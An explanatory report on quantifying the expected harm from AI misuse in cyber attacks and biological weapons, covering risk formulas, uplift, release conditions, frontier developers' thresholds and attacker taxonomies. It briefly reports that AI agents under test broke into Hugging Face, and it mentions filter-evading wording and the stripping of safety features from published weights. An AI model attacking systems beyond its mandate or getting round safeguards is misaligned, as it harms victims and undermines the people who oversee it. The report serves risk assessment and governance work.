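# Estimating expected harm from AI misuse in cyber attacks and biological weapons

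## What expected harm means and which decisions it informs

Expected harm is the average damage that a kind of attack is likely to cause per year. It is the product of three numbers: how many times people attempt the attack in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the average damage of a success. In AI safety, analysts use it to estimate the harm from misuse, where an AI model helps a person do harm. The leading developers track cyber attacks in particular, such as breaking into a company's network and holding its data to ransom, as well as biological weapons. The harm due to a model is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it.

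The estimate informs a few large decisions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) name two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*: whether to start a big training run and whether to release the finished model. A company that goes ahead accepts some level of risk, even if nobody there has written it down. The paper's example is a company whose release causes a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions.

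### From test result to safeguard

Developers mostly make these decisions with a safety framework, a published document that lists dangerous abilities and the developer's response to each. The main part of the framework is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. Staff test a new model and, if it has reached the threshold, put the safeguards in place before going further. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, which they could base on model abilities, estimates of risk or other factors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists capability thresholds as the most common choice.

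In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. OpenAI wrote that Astra, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

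Companies' safety rules are changing even as they apply them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting its framework after OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each step from research to internal use to outside release, and confirmed that the company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then proposed industry-wide limits. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it wants the first limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, with scores for how well the model predicts text as one of the measures.

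All of these measure a model or the protections around it. None of them estimates how many people would misuse the model, how often they would try, whom they would attack or what the victims would lose. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) criticize the frameworks in general for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They argue that capability is only the source of the risk, and that an analysis that stops there misses the attackers, their targets and the path to harm. For example, a threshold on a hacking test score would treat two models with the same score alike, even if a few hundred vetted security firms could use one and anyone could download the other.

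Some frameworks mention damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers one that defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. The reviewers still scored it 0% on whether it states a tolerable risk as a probability multiplied by a severity, because it attaches no probabilities to specific risks.

The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor guide to risk. The model's capabilities are a better guide, though they are harder to measure, and risk itself is the hardest of the three to measure. Koessler and colleagues call current risk estimates "highly unreliable", so they would keep using capability thresholds and use risk estimates to support them.

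### The calculation

The calculation runs separately for each risk channel, a route from one kind of attacker, through one kind of attack, to a harm. For a single channel:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. h is most naturally measured in dollars for cyber attacks and in casualties for biological attacks. An attacker must usually complete several stages to succeed, and P is the chance of completing all of them.

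The baseline is the value that any of these quantities would have without the AI model. Uplift is the increase over the baseline that is due to the model. To get the added harm, the analyst computes expected harm twice and subtracts:

added harm = (N × P × h with the model) − (N × P × h at baseline)

The total for a model is the sum of these differences over all the channels.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals attempt a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. Expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. Now suppose a new model makes the fraud easier. Attempts rise to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, while the loss per victim stays the same. Expected harm is now $36 million a year, so the model adds $16 million a year.

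The $16 million increase has three parts. If the model had only led to extra attempts, it would have added $4 million, for a total of $24 million. If it had only raised the success rate, it would have added $10 million, for a total of $30 million. The remaining $2 million comes from the two changes together, since the 200 extra attempts also succeed more often. Small gains in separate terms multiply, and an analyst who studies only the success rate will miss part of the harm. Murray and colleagues also split N into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, because a model can bring in new attackers as well as help existing ones work faster.

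The choice of baseline can change the answer a great deal. Murray and colleagues compare against attackers who make little or no use of AI. A company about to release a model may care more about marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Say a rival's model is already on the market and has pushed the toy fraud to 1,200 attempts at 2.5%, or $30 million a year. The new model's marginal contribution is then $6 million, although the gap between the present and a world without AI is still $16 million. Both figures are correct, and anyone quoting one should say which it is. (Murray and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the wider gap, so the term needs care when reading them.)

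Expected harm is an average, so it can be the same for frequent small losses and a rare, very large one. Twenty frauds a year at $1 million each and a 2% yearly chance of a single $1 billion disaster both come to $20 million a year, but most governments would not treat the two alike. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably understates the total where rare, enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

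The formula here covers only misuse. It is based on the number of human attackers and the help a model gives them, so it does not fit the July break-in at Hugging Face, where AI agents carried out the attack themselves.

### Where the numbers come from

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, and they published their method in December 2025 to give developers and regulators a repeatable way of filling in the formula. They borrowed most of its parts from industries such as nuclear power and tested it in depth on cyber attacks. It has six steps:

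1. Define the risk scenarios. The analysts combine kinds of attacker, target and attack, which in cyber gives 560 combinations, and keep a representative few.
2. Build a risk model for each scenario, breaking it into attackers, attempts per attacker, stages of the attack and damage.
3. Estimate every one of those numbers at baseline, using incident reports, historical rates and review by specialists.
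4. Choose risk indicators, which are measurable results that serve as indirect evidence for a number in the model. In practice these are scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks.
5. Estimate the uplift. Specialists judge what each number would become if attackers had a model able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing repeatedly from the specialists' ranges, so that the result is a spread of possible harm with the uncertainty still visible.

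Much of step 3 is based on data. Step 5 relies on judgement, collected through expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists give numerical estimates with ranges, discuss them and then revise them. One risk model can take a specialist up to a month of part-time work, so the team also tried language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity experts. In a small check on the baseline figures, the team altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario and sent it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer who knew that some values might be false.

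*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in proposing a common minimum threshold for all developers, with a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders can compare companies and check them. For cyber attacks, the paper calculates total harm in dollars. An estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage and the results of tests in which models attack a simulated company network come from outside sources. Nearly all the other inputs are assumptions, including how the damage divides among types of attack, how many attacks a model would add and how far access controls would cut misuse. The paper calls these figures "author-calibrated priors", meaning the authors' own starting guesses, and offers them as illustration. The calculation also counts only the help a model gives to attackers and sets its help to defenders at zero. For biological weapons, the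 paper sets out the structure of the calculation but gives no total, because Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support one.

### Release conditions

The same model can cause very different amounts of harm depending on its release condition, meaning the terms on which its developer lets people use it. Two technical ideas distinguish the main release conditions.

An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. When a developer offers a model through an API, the model stays on computers the developer controls, and customers send it questions over the internet and receive answers. The developer can monitor the traffic, block requests and close accounts. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights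 and enough hardware can run the model privately, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back.

Anterola and colleagues work with five release conditions, which run from the tightest to the loosest as follows.

| Release condition | Who can use the model | How an attacker might still benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer's own staff | A corrupt insider, a compromised system or theft of the model |
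| Trusted API | Customers who pass identity and other checks | A front company, a hijacked account or a purchase through someone else |
| Safety-filtered API | The general public, with strong filters on dangerous requests | Wording that slips past the filters |
| Public API | The general public, on ordinary terms | Signing up like any other customer |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Running a private copy, retraining it and removing its safety features |

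A single product may combine several of these access conditions. For example, a company may give the public a filtered version of a model and vetted security researchers a less restricted one, and each version then needs its own estimate. The effect of each condition also depends on the attacker. Identity checks may stop most amateurs but do little to stop an intelligence service that can pose as a legitimate business. Anterola and colleagues express such differences as multipliers on the harm under public API access.

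In the toy case, the 1,200 attempts and the 3% success rate apply to one release condition. If the developer had kept the model for its own staff, both numbers would have stayed close to the baseline. An estimate of the harm a model adds therefore means little without a stated release condition.

### What the estimate can decide

To act on an estimate of expected harm, a company or regulator needs something to compare it with, such as a risk threshold. This is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the organization will tolerate. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

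Koessler and colleagues describe two uses for risk thresholds in AI. In the direct use, a company estimates the risk of a planned release and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. In the indirect use, the company works out which model ability would produce the tolerable level of risk and makes that ability the capability threshold.

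The toy case can also be worked backwards, from a tolerable level of harm to a test-score threshold. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $5 million a year of added harm, which allows a total of $25 million. If attempts stay at 1,000, the success rate can rise to at most 2.5%. The threshold is then the test score at which specialists expect attackers to reach that rate. If the model also draws in 200 more attempts, the permitted rate drops to about 2.1%, and the threshold must also be lowered.

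The breakdown can also guide the choice of safeguards. A safeguard that removed the gain in success rate but not the extra attempts would cut the added harm from $16 million to $4 million, while one that stopped only the extra attempts would cut it to $10 million. Murray and colleagues want to use risk models in this way to decide where to direct scarce defensive effort and which tests to run next. If specialists could say only that the new success rate was between 2% and 6%, the added harm in the toy case would be between $4 million and $52 million, so a better measurement of that rate would be worthwhile.

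Because the ranges are so wide, few people propose basing a release decision on the estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They argue that a stated limit makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk its next product carries, but they worry that a strict limit also rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate. Anterola and colleagues likewise use their cyber calculation to inform where a threshold should go, not to determine whether a company may release a model.

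Calculating expected harm does not determine how much harm is tolerable. Someone has to weigh the harm against a model's benefits and the cost of safeguards, and decide how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies start experimenting with their own limits, but they regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set them.

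## Choosing expected harm as the measure and setting a tolerable level

Koessler and colleagues argue for setting the limit on risk itself, because deaths and losses are what people outside the company care about. A test score matters only as far as it predicts those harms, and a limit on a score that predicts them poorly may block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one.

Koessler and colleagues also want different risks measured in the same unit. A company that sets its cyber and biological thresholds separately may tolerate far more harm from one than from the other without noticing. If it estimates both in dollars or in deaths, it can see the difference and move staff and money accordingly. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would achieve this. A limit, however, commits the company to act if the estimate is too high, before it knows the result. It also leaves companies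 free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Otherwise, a regulator would have to prescribe safeguards while the technology is still changing.

A limit on expected harm needs an estimate that people can trust, but for AI there are few past incidents to base one on. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points, so neither has all the inputs to the formula. A strict limit also creates an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the wide range of plausible inputs makes that easy.

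For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission further tests from outsiders. It could also keep a capability threshold that an estimate suggested was too lax, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. That flexibility is sensible when the estimates are poor, but it leaves the company some of the discretion that a limit is supposed to remove.

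The first draft of voluntary guidance on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised developers to compare their risk estimates with a risk threshold when deciding whether to deploy a model. In their comments on the draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) objected that the estimates were too unreliable for this. They asked NIST to write about thresholds in general, and to use risk thresholds mainly for setting capability thresholds. Two of the five authors also wrote the Koessler paper, so the comments restate its position more than they independently support it.

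The commenters also point out that a model may score well on a weapons-knowledge benchmark because it has memorized the questions, and that a model with real ability may still be of little use to someone who cannot draw it out. A risk estimate based on the score can be wrong for either reason. NIST's second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is closer to what the commenters wanted. It recommends that developers estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat, then match safeguards to the model's expected capabilities and the risk they will tolerate.

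### How the companies word their thresholds

The table compares the cyber thresholds of three leading developers. OpenAI's entry comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the other two come from the comparison by Anterola and colleagues.

| Company and version | Cyber threshold, in brief | Worded as |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Ability |
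| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | None | Not applicable |

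Because the two thresholds are worded differently, a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI's staff can test for the ability directly. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the quantity that Koessler and colleagues favour, but it gives no figure for "severe", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same model meets it. Google DeepMind's method for setting thresholds also relies on ability, because the *Frontier Safety Framework* traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it.

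Thresholds based on a model's abilities can also be vague or miss some sources of harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the April 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects to the word "automating". A model could make human hackers far more productive well before it automated their work, and an expected-harm estimate would include the resulting harm.

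OpenAI defines its biological thresholds by what a model can do, too. A model reaches High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention. OpenAI cites harm as the reason for these thresholds, with more frequent attacks by non-state groups at High and possibly millions of deaths at Critical. Because the 2021 baseline predates today's AI models, the High biological threshold measures risk relative to a world without them rather than the marginal risk of one more release.

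Several of these documents changed in 2026. Anthropic's earlier policy described dangerous cyber abilities but put off setting a threshold. Version 3.0 of that policy dropped the category, although the company still tests for such abilities. Google DeepMind replaced version 3.0 of its framework on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new version keeps the critical capability levels and still covers cyber and biological misuse, but readers using the 3.0 sentence in the table should check it against the newer text. OpenAI had begun its rewrite but was still using the old labels in November, when it rated a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, "Critical".

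OpenAI also has a second document in force, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, in a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The two dollar figures differ by a factor of at least a hundred, yet the top cyber tier has almost the same wording in both documents. Calculations starting from such different figures would be unlikely to produce the same wording. OpenAI says in the newer document that it estimates the probability and severity of cyber and biological harm, but the published tiers contain no probabilities.

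### Dollars, deaths and the rate between them

The simplest approach is to measure harm from cyber attacks in dollars and harm from biological attacks in casualties. Anterola and colleagues likewise fix a separate unit for each domain in advance. Separate units become a problem when a company has to divide one safety budget between the two domains, or when a single attack causes both financial losses and casualties, as an attack on a hospital might.

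Economists convert deaths to dollars with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that rate, a 0.1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people amounts to five expected deaths a year, or $50 million.

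The dollar value placed on a death is based on small risks spread over many people, and few would accept the same amount per death as compensation for an epidemic. Measuring harm in dollars also treats taking $1 million from one insurance company as equal to taking a total of $1 million from a thousand pensioners.

Converting deaths to dollars can even change whether an attack exceeds a limit. An attack that kills 60 people and does $100 million of damage exceeds a limit of 50 deaths. At $10 million a life, however, its total harm is $700 million, which is under a limit of $1 billion. The limits in the documents above also imply different conversion rates. Fifty deaths against $1 billion implies $20 million a death, while 2,000 deaths against $200 billion, one reading of the *Preparedness Framework*, implies $100 million. Neither document presents its two figures as equivalent, so the difference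 is a reason for caution about conversion rather than a fault in the documents. An analyst does better to report deaths and dollars separately, and to convert only when a comparison requires it, with the rate stated.

### Choosing a benchmark

The most obvious benchmark comes from two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anterola and colleagues summarize them as requiring companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, meaning risks of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Comparing a model's added harm, in dollars per year, with the $1 billion figure may seem natural.

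California's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, so it can't be compared directly with annual expected harm. If a model leads to 1,200 extra frauds a year at $1 million each, the annual harm is $1.2 billion, but each fraud is only a thousandth of the legal figure. If a model creates a 1% yearly chance of a $20 billion attack on a power grid, the expected harm is only $200 million a year, but the attack would cause twenty times the legal figure. A direct comparison would put the frauds above the legal figure and the grid attack below it, even though the law is meant to address catastrophes like the grid attack.

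The legal figure also has no probability attached, so someone still has to decide how likely a catastrophe of that size is allowed to be. If a regulator would tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion incident, the expected harm is $10 million a year. At a 50% chance, it is $500 million a year.

The definitions of damage also differ, because the worldwide cybercrime estimate that Anterola and colleagues use includes spending on defence, whereas SB 53 counts property damage. They treat their worldwide figure as an order-of-magnitude anchor, and the comparison with the statute can be no more precise. An annual total of $30 billion suggests a problem on the scale that legislators had in mind, but the difference between $800 million and $1.3 billion is too small to be meaningful.

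The American aviation limit on catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, is complete because it specifies an event, a probability and a unit of exposure. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year and just met the limit would average one such failure every 20 years. Engineers can count flight hours and test parts, but AI models have no agreed equivalent of the flight hour, and attacks depend on people who choose their targets and adapt to defences.

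How strict a limit is also depends on the unit it applies to. Koessler and colleagues describe how American rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. Splitting a risk into more categories without lowering each limit raises the total allowed, and AI companies could do this by splitting their risk across more releases. If each release may add up to $100 million a year in expected harm, twenty releases that each add $50 million would all pass, though together they add $1 billion. A yearly limit for each company would prevent this, but the total would still depend on the number of companies.

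A company can stretch the baseline in a similar way by including the models it expects from competitors, which lets it excuse a reckless release on the ground that others will be reckless too. Koessler and colleagues recommend fixing the baseline in advance. They also recommend stating the permitted increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

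Regulators could set the tolerable level by surveying the public, looking at the risks people already accept, weighing costs against benefits, or borrowing a limit from another industry. Most seem to have borrowed, and many industries use the same limit of one in a million per year for an individual's risk of death. They agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people, where the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million down to one in 100 billion. A regulator who wanted to copy a limit for biological attacks would have to choose among figures that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

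### Frequent small losses and rare enormous ones

An average can hide the difference between frequent small losses and a rare, very large one. A thousand $1 million losses a year add up to $1 billion, which is also the expected yearly loss from a 0.1% yearly chance of losing $1 trillion. Over ten years, the small losses will almost certainly cost about $10 billion. The large risk has about a 99% chance of costing nothing in that time and about a 1% chance of costing $1 trillion.

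There are good reasons to treat the second risk as worse. Insurers can pool million-dollar losses, and police and security firms learn from each one. A trillion-dollar loss could be more than any insurer or most governments could cover, and nobody would have had smaller cases to learn from first. Koessler and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are larger or harder to reverse.

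Regulators elsewhere seldom rely on an average alone. They more often set several limits, permitting a lower probability for accidents that kill more people. The Dutch nuclear rule lowers the permitted probability especially fast, in proportion to the square of the number of deaths. The yearly limit is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore cuts the permitted expected deaths to a tenth.

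The square rule makes a great difference in the dollar example. Suppose a regulator accepts 1,000 losses a year of $1 million. A $1 trillion loss is a million times larger. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to size, the regulator would accept the larger loss once in 1,000 years, which is the 0.1% risk above. Under the square rule, it would accept that loss once in a billion years. The Dutch regulators never meant their rule to cover such a wide range of losses, but the exercise shows how much an average leaves out about attitudes to disaster.

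A simple remedy is to add a second limit. A regulator might require expected harm to stay below $2 billion a year and the yearly chance of any single loss above $100 billion to stay below one in 100,000. The thousand small losses meet both limits, while the trillion-dollar risk meets the first but exceeds the second by a factor of 100.

The second limit relies on the numbers that analysts know least about. A decade would pass without the disaster 99% of the time if the true yearly chance were 0.1%, and 90% of the time if it were 1%, so a decade without one barely helps analysts tell the two apart. Establishing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was 0.1% or less would take about 3,000 years without the disaster, even if nothing else changed. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a biological attack into stages and asking separate assessors about each. Specialists can judge a stage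 more easily than a catastrophe, but their errors multiply. If the assessors of five stages each put its probability too low by a factor of two, the final probability is too low by a factor of 32.

Defenders of numerical limits can answer that thresholds written in words depend on the same guesses. A company that requires strong safeguards only once a model can help novices make a known pathogen has assumed something about how many novices would try and how often they would succeed. Phrases such as "meaningful" assistance and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk leave that assumption unstated, so outsiders cannot dispute it.

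Writing down where the guesses are does not make them more accurate. Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because further testing may settle whether a model has reached one, so a company can treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule that out, as OpenAI has done with some models. If the same rule were applied to a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, no model would ever pass, since no evidence could rule the chance out. A limit on very large losses is therefore more useful as a trigger for extra work than as a test that a model must pass. If the upper end of the specialists' range exceeded the limit, the company would have to add safeguards or seek outside review, and publish the assumption that put the estimate above the limit.

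### Whether to subtract benefits

Everything so far counts only harm, but AI models also do a great deal of good, some of which reduces that harm. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high in severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Defenders and attackers want the same ability, so an estimate that counts only attackers will overstate the added harm if defenders find and fix the flaws first.

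The calculation should include AI's help in finding and repairing software flaws, because a repaired flaw lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. But estimates of this benefit need evidence as good as that required for estimates of harm. Counting the flaws found doesn't show how many attacks were prevented, since criminals might never have discovered most of those flaws and many users install fixes late.

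The formula leaves out other benefits, such as new medicines or higher productivity. If a company could subtract them from expected harm, a profitable enough model could offset almost any chance of an epidemic, and the people who died would not be the ones who had gained. Koessler and colleagues would instead count these benefits when setting the limit, so that more valuable technologies have higher limits. International shipping regulators have tried this. They borrowed a ratio of benefit to deaths from aviation and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model produced it.

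## Listing the ways a model can help an attacker

An estimate of a model's added harm is a sum over risk channels, so its accuracy depends on the list of channels. The estimate leaves out the harm from any missing channel and counts some harm twice if channels overlap.

### Attackers, targets and attack types

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built such a list for cyber attacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describing each attack by its attacker, target and type. They also considered the attacker's motive and the target's defences, but decided that these mostly follow from the other three. Five classes of attacker, the US government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors and seven types of attack would give the 560 combinations that SaferAI's method starts from.

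The attacker classes come from RAND, an American research institute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists them as (1) amateur attempts, (2) opportunistic work by professionals, (3) crime syndicates and insiders, (4) standard operations by leading hacking institutions, and (5) the top-priority operations of the best of those institutions. A typical class 2 operation involves one person with good security skills, a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. RAND ranks operations rather than people, so Murray and colleagues group attackers into tiers of skill and resources by placing each in the highest class it could manage.

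The team cut the 560 combinations to nine by favouring attacks that have been common in the past, dropping combinations that seemed unrealistic or where AI would hardly help, and merging near-duplicates. The table lists the nine scenarios beside the ten cyber pathways of Anterola and colleagues, who use five tiers adapted from RAND's.

| Tier | Murray and colleagues, nine scenarios | Anterola and colleagues, ten pathways |
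|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing (deceptive messages) | Account takeover by phishing; off-the-shelf malware |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords; stealing logins to sell | Business email fraud; ransomware against small firms |
| 3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Ransomware against large firms; data theft and extortion |
| 4 | Disrupting a small infrastructure site; disrupting a large one | Attacks on well-defended organizations through unknown flaws; attacks through a software supplier |
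| 5 | Espionage | Disrupting critical infrastructure; compromise on a national scale |

The tiers do not match across the two lists. Ransomware against small firms is in tier 3 on one and tier 2 on the other, and disrupting infrastructure is in tier 4 on one and tier 5 on the other. A figure for "tier 3 harm" from one paper therefore can't be compared with a "tier 3" figure from the other.

The lists also serve different purposes. Murray and colleagues chose a sample, so adding up their nine results would not give a worldwide total. They concede that covering most of the world's cyber risk would take many more models. Anterola and colleagues divide a worldwide total among their ten pathways, so every cybercrime has to fit one of them. But denial of service, in which an attacker floods a website or network until it stops working, does not obviously fit any of the ten.

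For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use four attacker tiers: novices with basic scientific training, semi-skilled people with about a master's degree, expert teams with laboratory access, and state programmes. Novices using a known agent correspond to the companies' lower thresholds, such as OpenAI's High, and expert teams correspond to the upper ones, such as Critical. Neither set of thresholds covers state programmes. The target is always the civilian population, so the list excludes attacks on crops or livestock.

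The rules for shortening a list are based on what was common or realistic when attackers had little help from AI, so they can exclude attacks that AI makes realistic. Murray and colleagues drop hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, for instance, but a capable enough model might make that combination realistic. In their method paper, they partly allow for this by adding a few novel scenarios and asking which attacks AI might make possible for the first time. An analyst should also keep the discarded combinations and review them whenever a much more capable model appears.

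### Describing the attacker

Labels such as "novice" and "well-resourced" are imprecise. Zhang compared how twelve AI developers describe attackers in their safety policies. Magic, one of the smaller developers, was unusually specific. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million to spend on computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang also found that DeepSeek and MiniMax had disclosed very little about the attackers they had in mind, even though they publish their models' weights and so cannot withdraw a model after its release.

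Zhang's remedy, proposed in a master's project at Tsinghua University, is to describe every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A developer would choose a level for each before testing a model, much as medical researchers publish their analysis plan before a trial. Zhang designed the taxonomy mainly for developers of open-weight models, because they have only one chance to get the release decision right.

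An attacker with more time or money can run a model more times, which raises the chance of at least one success. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 2% of tries, and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success is about 10% in five tries and about 87% in 100. A company that reports only the five-try figure has assumed, perhaps unintentionally, that the attacker has little money or time.

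The six attributes also produce too many combinations to analyze. Even three levels for each would give 729 profiles, so the analyst again has to choose a few. And even a precise profile doesn't include the number of people who fit it, which the formula for expected harm requires.

### What a model can change

On any channel, a model can increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, or the damage each success causes. It can also help attackers reach larger or better-defended targets.

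Murray and colleagues measure several of these changes as ratios. Their "volume uplift" is the number of attempts with the model divided by the number at baseline, and their "efficacy uplift" is the same ratio for the chance of success. In the toy fraud case, attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,200 and the success rate from 2% to 3%, so volume uplift is 1.2 and efficacy uplift is 1.5. Expected harm rose by a factor of 1.8, the product of the two.

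Of the $16 million of added harm, $4 million comes from the change in volume alone, $10 million from the change in success alone and $2 million from the interaction between them. If the model had also raised the damage per success by 10%, the added harm would be $19.6 million and would have seven parts, with three from single changes, three from interactions between pairs of changes and one from the interaction of all three.

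To say how much each change contributed, an analyst has to divide the shared $2 million. One method is the Shapley value, which averages a change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. If the extra attempts came first, they would account for $4 million and the better success rate for $12 million. In the other order, the figures would be $6 million and $10 million. The averages are $5 million for the extra attempts and $11 million for the better success rate. Because the terms multiply, Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithms of the ratios, which in the toy case gives nearly the same shares, 31% and 69%.

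Anterola and colleagues found that no single factor drove the increase in all nine of their scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, partly because more attempts raise the risk of arrest and require more equipment. Most of these estimates came from language models playing the part of specialists judging the AI of late 2025. The reasoning also depends on people running the attacks. The researchers point out that with full automation, the number of attempts might depend on what the model can do rather than on how many criminals there are.

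Anterola and colleagues calculate their published cyber total by multiplying the extra attempts by the success rate of those attempts. This leaves out existing attackers who succeed more often with the model's help. In the toy case, that method would give 200 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $6 million, and would miss the other $10 million. They also give a more general formula that includes these extra successes.

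The average success rate can also fall while harm rises. Anterola and colleagues expect this in their top two tiers, where a model would attract less skilled people. Most of them would fail, but the few who succeeded would add to the harm.

A similar problem arises when attackers move to bigger targets, which Murray and colleagues call "target uplift". Suppose that criminals in the toy case still make 1,000 attempts, but a model lets them aim 100 of these at large companies, where 1% succeed and each success costs $10 million. Those 100 attempts used to cause $2 million of harm and now cause $10 million. Yet the average success rate has dropped from 2% to 1.9%, so someone who measured only success rates would conclude that the model had made the attackers slightly worse. Attacks on large companies therefore need to be counted as a separate channel.

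Murray and colleagues paired small and large targets in their scenarios to look for this effect, and found mixed results. For ransomware, the number of attackers targeting small firms rose, but the number targeting large firms hardly rose. For infrastructure, the number attacking large sites rose relative to the number attacking small ones, especially with more capable AI, though successful attacks still rose less at the large sites.

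### Looking for the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) look instead at the resources an attack takes. According to the summary by Murray and colleagues, they drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks, and divided each attack into steps. Specialists then identified the bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and the researchers measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps take.

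Cost matters because it limits how often an attacker can try. Suppose an attack costs $10,000, including $6,000 for one step. If AI halves the cost of that step, the whole attack costs $7,000, and the same budget pays for 43% more attempts. If AI instead halves the cost of a $500 step, the budget pays for less than 3% more. The chance that an attempt succeeds might be the same in each case, so an analyst who looked only at that chance would see no difference.

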